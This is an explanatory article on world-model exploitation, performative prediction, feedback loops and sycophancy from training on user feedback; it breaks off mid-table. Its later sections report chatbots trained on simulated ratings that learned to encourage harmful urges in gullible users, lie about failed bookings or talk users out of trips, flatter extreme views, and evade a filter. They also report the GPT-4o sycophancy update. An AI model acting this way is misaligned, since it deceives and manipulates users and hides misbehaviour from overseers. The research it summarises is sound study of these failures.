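Since a forecast that is equally wrong about every policy does no harm to the choice between them, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by ranking. The real dynamics T and the world model T̂ are exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π).

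π′ does better than π in the model but worse in reality. This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, with two sets of dynamics in place of two reward functions.

The main theorem mirrors the one for rewards. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two sets of dynamics are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Again, considering only good or almost deterministic policies does not rule out exploitation. The lowest-temperature Doom model comes close to giving every policy the same return, which shows that a model can avoid exploitation in this sense and still be useless.

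The proof needs a different argument from the one for rewards, because a policy's visit counts change with the dynamics. It uses the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the two returns rise fastest in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy gives a pair of policies that the returns rank in opposite orders, as it did for rewards. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, they must agree everywhere because the returns are ratios of polynomials, and the two rankings are identical.

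Every case of exploitation can also be turned into a case of reward hacking. In an inverted pair, the world model ranks policy π′ above policy π, but π gets more true reward under the real dynamics. We can keep those dynamics and define a new reward that equals, for each state and action, the visit count of π′ minus the visit count of π. Policy π′ gets more of this new reward than π, while π still gets more of the true reward, so the two rewards are hackable. The construction reproduces only this inverted pair, not the model's whole ranking.

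A wrong world model can't reproduce every mistake that a proxy reward causes. Suppose that in every state the true reward is 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and the proxy reward is the opposite. The proxy wrongly ranks a policy that always takes B above one that always takes A. Planning with the true reward and a wrong world model can't produce this mistake, because each policy earns the same true reward whatever states follow.

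Skalse and colleagues showed that for finite sets of policies, there is usually a proxy that is safe without copying the true ranking. There is no such guarantee for world models. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the counterexample consists of three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same, correct order. Nobody has yet found conditions that separate safe finite sets from unsafe ones.

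### The safe horizon

Like the theorem about rewards, this one counts an inversion even if the difference is tiny, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a tolerance, ε. The two sets of dynamics are ε-exploitable if π beats π′ by more than ε in reality and π′ beats π by more than ε in the model. The model's error, δ, is the largest total variation distance between T and T̂ across all states and actions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sets of predictions give to the same event, so δ = 0.01 means that no probability for the next step is off by more than one percentage point.

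If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no pair of policies is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The derivation starts from the largest possible difference B between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. With effective horizon h,

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

An inversion by more than ε on both sides requires the two policies' errors to add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so this cannot happen if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the formula.

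With ε = 1, the most a policy can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 gives 101 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore makes the safe horizon about nine times as long.

This is partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the maximum return grows with the horizon. A tolerance of one unit is 9% of the maximum return at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If developers instead tolerate inversions of up to a tenth of the maximum return, the same equation gives a safe horizon of about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001. Reducing δ a hundredfold then makes the safe horizon about 92 times longer.

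Any longer horizon can be unsafe, as an example with two states proves. One state pays 1 per step, and the other is a trap that pays nothing and has no way out. In reality, action A always stays in the paying state, while action B has a 1% chance at each step of falling into the trap. The model swaps the effects of the two actions, so none of its predicted probabilities is off by more than one percentage point. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A earns 11 and always choosing B earns 10, but the model predicts 10 for A and 11 for B, so a system planning with it would choose B.

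The formula applies only to finite sets of states and actions. Because δ is a worst case, one badly wrong prediction about a situation that no sensible policy would reach can bring H down to 1 + ε. In the paper's illustration at γ = 0.9, the largest inversion between two sets of dynamics was 0.66, but the theorem could rule out only inversions above 8.79. Developers also can't calculate δ without knowing the real dynamics. The formula is more useful for seeing how error and horizon trade off than for setting a product's horizon.

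### Short rollouts and pessimism

An obvious precaution is to keep rollouts short. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that looks a few steps ahead, acts, and replans from the state it actually reaches. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, its predicted returns stayed close to its actual returns. The paper suggests that this is probably due to the short horizon and constant replanning, but it made the comparison on only one task.

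If a system's objective covers the next 100 steps but its rollouts simulate only 5, it needs another way to value the rest, usually a learned estimate of future return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that estimate is weighted at 95% after a 5-step rollout and 13% after a 200-step rollout. The estimate is often too high for unfamiliar actions, and short rollouts then replace errors from the world model with errors from the estimate.

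Most methods that learn from a fixed set of records therefore combine short rollouts with pessimism about unfamiliar situations. Many measure unfamiliarity by training several world models, called an ensemble, on the same data and checking how much their predictions differ, since they tend to disagree more where data are scarce. *RENEW* summarises three well-known methods from 2020 and 2021. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted return when the models disagree, MOReL stops a rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold, and COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty directly. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies pessimism to robots that train in video generated by a world model, and penalises action sequences for which that video is badly hallucinated.

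A pessimistic system passes up good options that are missing from its data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The data cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty on unfamiliar options, a system always plays the machine it knows, even if the other pays out far more often. Without a penalty, a system can learn to try the unknown machine briefly and then commit to the better one, though the trial slightly reduces its winnings when the unknown machine is worse.

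Their method, NEUBAY, has no penalty and no fixed limit on rollouts. It trains 100 world models and continues a rollout until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of its rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The researchers then changed one setting at a time, with these average scores on 12 simulated walking and running tasks:

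| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| NEUBAY: 100 models, no penalty, longest rollouts | 80.1 |
| 5 models instead of 100 | 65.9 |
| Small penalty for disagreement | 80.4 |
| Large penalty for disagreement | 57.4 |
| Rollouts stop at a much lower level of disagreement | 22.5 |

The system in the last row had neither long rollouts nor pessimism, and its estimates of future return became much too high, as expected from the argument about short rollouts. The result doesn't conflict with the safe horizon, because δ is a worst case over all situations, while NEUBAY is designed to stop each rollout before it reaches the situations where the model is poor.

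Pessimistic methods still did somewhat better overall. The best of them averaged 83.6 on these 12 tasks, and on maze tasks the best pessimistic model-based method scored 64.9 against NEUBAY's 28.8. Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 with middling quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with middling quality and narrow coverage. On one hopping task, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common practice in this field but impossible for a developer who has only the records.

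Ensembles and other uncertainty estimates help only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the error is high. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) compared two world models of a humanoid robot. The spread of the smaller model's predictions was only about a quarter of their error, so it gave little warning. On three real-robot tasks, policies trained with models of this smaller type alone never succeeded.

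### Repairing the model

Developers can also try to correct a world model's errors rather than avoid them. In *RENEW*, a labeller compares pairs of short transitions imagined by the model and chooses the one that looks more physically realistic. Training then raises the probability that the model gives to the chosen transition. The labeller has to judge realism rather than success, because the more successful of two imagined routes through a maze might pass through a wall, and choosing it would reinforce the error.

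Comparisons carry little information, and the simplest version of the method needed about a million of them to match what a model learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. *RENEW* reduces the number of labels needed by collecting comparisons mainly in situations where an ensemble's predictions disagree. With 1,600 comparisons chosen this way, the accuracy of a model of 10 × 10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly. In the puzzle game Sokoban, targeted comparisons improved the model, while evenly spread ones made it worse, apparently by overwriting what it had already learned.

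All these comparisons came from a program that knew the true dynamics, and the environments were small. The experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty. They did not test whether policies trained in the repaired model did better in the real environment, and the work on objective mismatch is a reason not to assume they would. People are good at noticing a box that passes through a wall, but they could not tell from one comparison that a 2% risk should have been 1%. The two-state example shows that errors of this size can reverse a ranking.

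New data from the real environment can correct subtle errors as well as obvious ones, provided the data cover the right situations. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained video models of a robot arm. Human demonstrations mostly show successful attempts, and a model trained on them often predicted success when the real robot would have failed. A policy trained inside that model exploited the false successes and did worse on the real robot. The researchers then had the robot play with objects unsupervised, for up to eight hours at a time, and trained a model on 30 hours of this play. Across 18 policies, this model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. Policies trained inside it improved on the real robot, although the model still hallucinated at times. A model trained on people's free play with the same objects gave the worst predictions of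 the policies' success, so variety alone was not enough.

Amigo and colleagues used policies that exploited their world model's errors to decide which data to collect. Their humanoid had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. One policy trained inside the world model moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. Another pulled the box closer without touching it. The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, recorded the results and retrained the model. They did this seven times and added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. In the retrained model's rollouts, the box no longer moved by itself.

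The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that only imitated demonstrations and 1 for a policy trained in the same world model with a standard algorithm. Repairing the model was therefore not enough by itself. The method also requires developers to run a policy they know is faulty. That may be acceptable for a robot reaching for a box, but *RENEW* notes that collecting near-failure data for self-driving cars is dangerous.

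Real feedback corrects a model only for the actions the policy takes and the states it reaches. If the model overestimates an action's value, the policy will tend to try it, and the disappointing result becomes new data. If the model underestimates the value, the policy avoids the action and the error can persist indefinitely. Data gathered this way can be narrow. When Lambert and colleagues trained a cart-and-pole model on data its own controller had gathered, its predictions for the full range of states quickly got worse. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding a controller for visiting situations that its model predicts badly, though this takes time and produces some poor results. Without some such exploration, a video service whose model wrongly predicts that viewers will abandon slow documentaries will not recommend them, and so will not collect the data that could correct the prediction.

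## What happens when a deployed system changes the data it is retrained on?

When a model's forecasts stop matching what people do, developers usually retrain it on newer records. In a closed loop, the old model has influenced those records, and the new model will influence the next ones. Repeated retraining may not settle on a stable model, and if it does, that model may not be the best one available.

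### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its standard form. It defines a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. A weather forecast does not change the weather, so its D(θ) is the same for every θ. For a bank's credit model, D(θ) depends on θ, because the bank charges higher interest to applicants whom the model rates as risky, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default.

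Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a record z. In repeated retraining, each new model minimises the average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it would itself produce. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced gives back the same model.

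Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to the video service. Suppose the service predicts whether people will finish a video. If predictions had no effect, 70% of subscribers and 30% of other viewers would finish it. But the service promotes the video to people it expects to finish, so each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50% moves the share who finish by 0.2 points in the same direction. The model has one parameter, θ, and predicts 50% + θ for subscribers and 50% − θ for everyone else.

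A first model that predicts 70% for subscribers causes 74% of them to finish. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% finish. The predictions soon reach 75%, at which point 75% of subscribers do finish and retraining changes nothing. The optimal model makes a more extreme prediction:

| Model | Prediction for subscribers | Subscribers who finish | Squared error on the stable model's data | Squared error on its own data |
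|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model is less well calibrated for subscribers than the stable model, since it predicts 83.3% when only 76.7% finish. Its error is still lower, because its exaggerated predictions make viewers' behaviour more uniform and therefore easier to predict. Retraining from the stable model would never lead to the optimal model, because the optimal model has the higher error on the data available at that point.

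In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways of reducing performative risk. Learning fits the model to the data as they are, while steering moves people towards behaviour that the model predicts well. They compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data collected there never contradict the model. An optimal model is not necessarily better for anyone except the developer, since "optimal" refers only to the loss. A service can reduce its loss by making people's habits more predictable, whether or not the new habits are good for them.

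### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

ρ = sensitivity × smoothness / curvature.

Sensitivity is how far the data distribution moves, in earth mover's distance, per unit change in the parameters. Earth mover's distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Smoothness is how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and curvature is how strongly the loss bends upwards around its minimum. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the finished-videos example, each round reduces the remaining distance to the stable model to a fifth.

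Convergence to a stable model does not guarantee low performative risk. The stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence on the data, but they can be far apart when that influence is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, and retraining still converges to it if ρ is between one half and 1.

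The condition on ρ also rules out many ordinary uses of prediction. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, the help always works, and nobody graduates without it. If the model predicts that students will graduate, the school withholds help and they don't. The retrained model then predicts failure, so the school helps them and they graduate. Retraining alternates between the two predictions forever, and no single model is stable. This example is an extreme version of a real pattern. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin public schools, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff for help.

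Farina and Perdomo avoid the condition by letting the developer choose at random among several models. Their result covers any no-regret learning method, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, whatever data arrive. Many common online learning methods, including some forms of gradient descent, have this property when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). After T rounds, picking at random among the T models used so far gives an approximately stable mixture. No single model would have improved on the mixture's average loss, on the data the mixture produced, by more than the total regret divided by T. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond to predictions.

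In the school example, one such method retrains on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch. Its predictions approach 50%, which is also optimal in this case. Like a stable model, a stable mixture is not always optimal. Using a mixture also requires an institution to accept that two students with identical records may get different predictions by chance.

Reaching a stable mixture this way can take many deployments. For convex losses in general, reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same two researchers, describes a method that needs only a roughly fixed number of extra deployments for each tenfold reduction. That number grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is in the billions for large neural networks, and their losses are not convex.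 The paper also rejects as "patently false in practice" the older assumption that a deployed model has a weak, smooth influence on the data.

### A loop with a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining does when a model's influence is strong. His main example is a service that predicts how long people will watch each video. Videos with high predictions get prominent positions, so people watch them for longer. Average viewing time is then

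α f* + β f,

where f is the service's prediction and f* is the stable signal, some property of the video that the service does not affect. The constant α is the strength of the signal and β is the strength of the feedback. The service trains its next model to minimise squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which discourages large predictions. For each video, the best new prediction is the average viewing time divided by 1 + δ, so

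fₜ₊₁ = (α f* + β fₜ) / (1 + δ).

If predictions settle, they settle at α f*/(1 + δ − β), and they do so whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Take a video with a signal of 10 minutes, and let α = 1:

| Round | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.2, δ = 0 | β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 53.7 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 99.3 | 25.7 |
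| Limit | 20.0 | none | 33.3 |

With weak feedback, predictions settle at twice the signal. With strong feedback and no penalty, each rise in the prediction causes a larger rise in viewing, so the predictions grow without limit. Adding the penalty makes them settle at 3.33 times the signal.

The penalty keeps the prediction at 33.3 minutes only by holding it below what people actually watch, which is 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50 minutes, so the prediction is stable but inaccurate. Without the penalty, the formula gives a stable point of −50 minutes for this video. No service could use that prediction, and retraining would move away from it.

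The service does recover the ranking of videos by signal, because every prediction ends up as the same multiple of its video's signal. Hardt proves that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment has the same effect for any positive β. With this rescaling, once the angle between the predictions and the signal is small, each round multiplies it by roughly β/(α + β). If β is nine times α, the angle takes about 22 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its size, which could be most of a year for a platform that deploys a new model a few dozen times a year.

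The developers can estimate the strength of the feedback from two consecutive rounds of retraining. In the last column of the table, the first round raised the prediction by 4.67 minutes and the second by 3.73. Dividing the second increase by the first gives 0.8, and multiplying that by 1 + δ = 1.5 gives β = 1.2. The developers can then calculate the signal as 1.5 × (14.67 − 0.8 × 10) = 10 minutes. For a whole catalogue, Hardt's formula combines the changes across all videos into one ratio.

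This method works only if α f* and β stay the same in both rounds. Suppose a school holiday raises the signal to 11 minutes before the second round. The prediction then rises by 4.4 minutes instead of 3.73, and the same calculation gives β = 1.41 and a signal of 7.9 minutes. The developers would overestimate their influence and underestimate the video's appeal. Hardt notes that such changes prevent the method from isolating β unless developers know something about how the signal and the feedback vary.

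The ranking can also go wrong if feedback differs between videos. Suppose a tutorial has a signal of 10 and β = 0.2, while a sensational clip has a signal of 8 and β = 0.6, perhaps because people click on it whenever it appears near the top. With no penalty, retraining converges to predictions of 10/0.8 = 12.5 for the tutorial and 8/0.4 = 20 for the clip, so the clip ranks first despite its weaker signal.

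A larger doubt is what the signal f* represents. Hardt suggests that it might represent a video's quality, but the mathematics requires only that the service's predictions do not affect it, so it could equally be the appeal of a thumbnail. If a clip's thumbnail keeps people watching for 10 minutes and a tutorial's for 6, retraining will rank the clip first, however little its viewers gain from it. This is an inference from Hardt's assumptions, not one of his results. Retraining without a penalty brings the forecast J(R̂,T̂) closer to the viewing that the service records, J(R̂,Tπ), but does not address the wrong-reward gap between that viewing and what people value.

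### Loops that run away

Other researchers have found feedback loops that amplify small differences or chance. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. It models the process as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Every day the police department draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

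If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the urn's starting balls, so the department never learns that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually receives all the patrols, with probability 1. A visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to the first area, and each added ball makes another visit there more likely.

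Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, using historical incident records and estimates of drug use. If the simulated department had allocated patrols in proportion to estimated drug use, it would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first area, but it ended up sending 100%.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because people can report a crime where no officer is present. When reported and discovered incidents had equal weight, the allocation was closer to correct but still wrong. For the Oakland rates, the paper's formula gives about 60%, which is a small error, but the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. In a separate simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system, the loop seemed to persist even with many reported incidents.

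The department in this model errs because it counts crime records without adjusting for how often officers patrolled each area. If officers spend 90% of their days in one of two equally safe areas, they will find nine times as much crime there. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding 90% of the records from that area and 10% of those from the other, which leaves equal numbers. With this change, the simulated urns settled near the correct shares. The remedy assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is, and the researchers warn that it may fail otherwise.

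Hardt's service avoids this error because it predicts average viewing time per video. Showing a video more often gives the service more observations of it, but these do not raise the average. His proof also requires every video to keep appearing in the data. A service that stopped showing some videos would lose that guarantee, as a police department does when it stops visiting an area.

Recommendations can also change the signal itself. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item shifts each time the item appears, by an amount that depends on the item and on whether the user clicks. The paper proves that interest goes to extremes under mild conditions. For example, this happens if the item keeps appearing, the shifts have a maximum size, and interest tends to rise when it is already high and fall when it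 is already low.

"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" compared five simulated recommenders, each of which showed five items at a time. Users' interests became extreme fastest when the recommender knew which items would reinforce themselves most quickly, and next fastest when it knew the user's current interests exactly. Two methods that learned from clicks while also trying unfamiliar items were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. More accurate predictions made the problem worse because they led the recommender to show people more of what they already liked. Random recommendations only delayed the outcome. To prevent it, a service would have to limit how often it shows each item, which requires a steady supply of new ones.

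Jiang and colleagues assumed that interests reinforce themselves, while Hardt assumed an underlying signal that recommendations cannot change. Neither paper tests its assumption on real users. Jiang and colleagues review field studies with conflicting results. One found that the films recommended and watched on the site MovieLens became less varied over time, while several studies of online news found evidence against echo chambers.

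### Training on text that models wrote

Language models trained on web pages learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, and researchers call the decline that can follow model collapse. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the best-known findings. Shumailov and colleagues showed that indiscriminate training on generated data makes rare kinds of examples disappear, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported that models can avoid collapse if generated data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. Hardt treats the real data as a stable signal. If 10% of each round's training text is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by 10% per round. If developers instead keep all earlier text and 10% of each addition is real, each tenfold reduction in that distance multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about ten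 billion. Accumulating data can therefore keep a model from getting worse but do little to repair it. Hardt assumes unlimited samples and perfect training. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output would not change, so the loss of rare examples must come from the sampling and training errors that his analysis leaves out.

### Learners that profit from the shift

In ordinary retraining, any steering is a side effect, because each new model is fitted to records that it cannot change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies training methods that reward steering. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news service judged by how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away readers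 whose clicks are hard to predict.

They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed if the training method would teach the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for example because the behaviour is too hard to learn. The incentive to drive readers away is present in the news service, but it stays hidden if the training method ignores how today's articles affect tomorrow's readership.

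Krueger and colleagues built two simple environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether a method keeps such incentives hidden. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this worse prediction, which reduces accuracy now but makes the next step easier.

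The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but gains it one point on the next step. The learner has a discount factor of 0, so it should count only the immediate reward and defect every time. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test, even though it scores higher, because it has learned to change its future situation.

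Ordinary learning methods passed both tests, but learners often failed when trained with population-based training in large populations. This method runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Failures were more common when selection happened more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that has been cooperating starts each step in a better position and earns 0 points, while a habitual defector loses half a point. Selection therefore copies the cooperator, even though each learner's own training still rewards defection.

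A discount factor of 0 was not a complete safeguard even without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that repeats its last move most of the time usually cooperates just after cooperating and defects just after defecting. Its estimated value for cooperating therefore includes the benefits of having cooperated on the previous move.

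Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the one that cooperated gains no advantage in selection. Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary learning. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

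Context swapping did not work well in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, where showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests more and the readership faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the incentive. The researchers had built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can enlarge a shift but does not estimate how large the shift would be on a real platform.

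A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender has the best metrics after months of use selects in a broadly similar way, although Krueger and colleagues did not test that case. They point out that the same incentive arises when a system is trained on people's feedback, because the system can get better ratings by changing what people like.

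## What happens when users' reactions become the reward?

Companies that run chatbots can collect users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a heart on a reply or a return visit the next day, at almost no cost. Users react to answers about their own lives and work, whereas paid annotators follow written guidelines and usually have no stake in the conversations they judge. Users also describe themselves as they talk, so a model has more information about them than about annotators. This makes it easier for training to produce sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

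### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot over repeated rounds on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. A second language model supplied the ratings and, in longer conversations, the user's later messages. After each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, then used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization to train the chatbot toward the good examples and away from the bad. The updated chatbot produced the conversations for the next round.

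The researchers picked four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
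| Advice on a risky act | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot rarely did anything harmful, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways. The third setting resembles the induced shifts that Krueger and colleagues studied, because the chatbot's advice changes what the user does, which changes the user's later ratings.

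At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which seems unrealistic for people seeking therapy, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users approved of harmful encouragement and had background details suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The others were independent and gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in that group while behaving properly with everyone else. The researchers report that the chatbot also targeted these users when it was not told that they were gullible.

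Such a small group matters because a chatbot can raise its approval by treating that group differently. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable approve only of encouragement, and everyone else approves only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. One that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets 100%. To the developer, the rise from 98% to 100% would look like a modest improvement to the product.

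Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data. They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. GPT-4o-mini detected this kind of steering less easily than open lies. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the obvious harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline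 conversations that remained.

Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark often did not change after training. When 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the chatbot still encouraged harm in the therapy setting. The trained behaviour depended on cues in particular users' messages, which general tests are unlikely to include.

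The simulated users are the weakest part of this evidence. The booking setting requires the fewest assumptions, since any customer might be unable to see a failed tool call. The therapy setting assumes that some people will reward encouragement that harms them, and nobody knows what share of real users would. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is also unrealistic, because they made the simulated users who did the harmful thing enjoy it. Real reactions are also much sparser than the simulated ratings, and companies usually combine them with other rewards. Williams and colleagues did not test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Their experiments show what a model can learn from exploitable ratings, but not how fast a commercial chatbot would learn it, or whether it would at all.

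### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as they had expected. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

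The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how different users respond to different versions of a product, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the evaluation and A/B test results and launched the update.

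In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs signal probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither statement compares a version trained with the thumbs signal to an otherwise identical version trained without it, so the effect of the ratings remains unmeasured.

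A New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites four employees as saying that users of the version that won the A/B test were more likely to come back every day. The Decoder's summary of the investigation says the team responsible for the model's behaviour found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI's account says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both the company released the update despite staff concerns because the user metrics were good.

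OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results were positive. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and introduce an optional trial phase for some updates. In the shorter statement, it promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Neither statement includes results from these commitments.

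### A live test with heart reactions

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama chatbot in the same way except for the weight they gave to a "Love" reward. This reward was a model's prediction of whether users of Meta AI would put a heart on a reply. All three versions were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety. The researchers then randomly assigned each user to one version and collected reactions to at least a million prompts per version.

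| Weight on the Love reward | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

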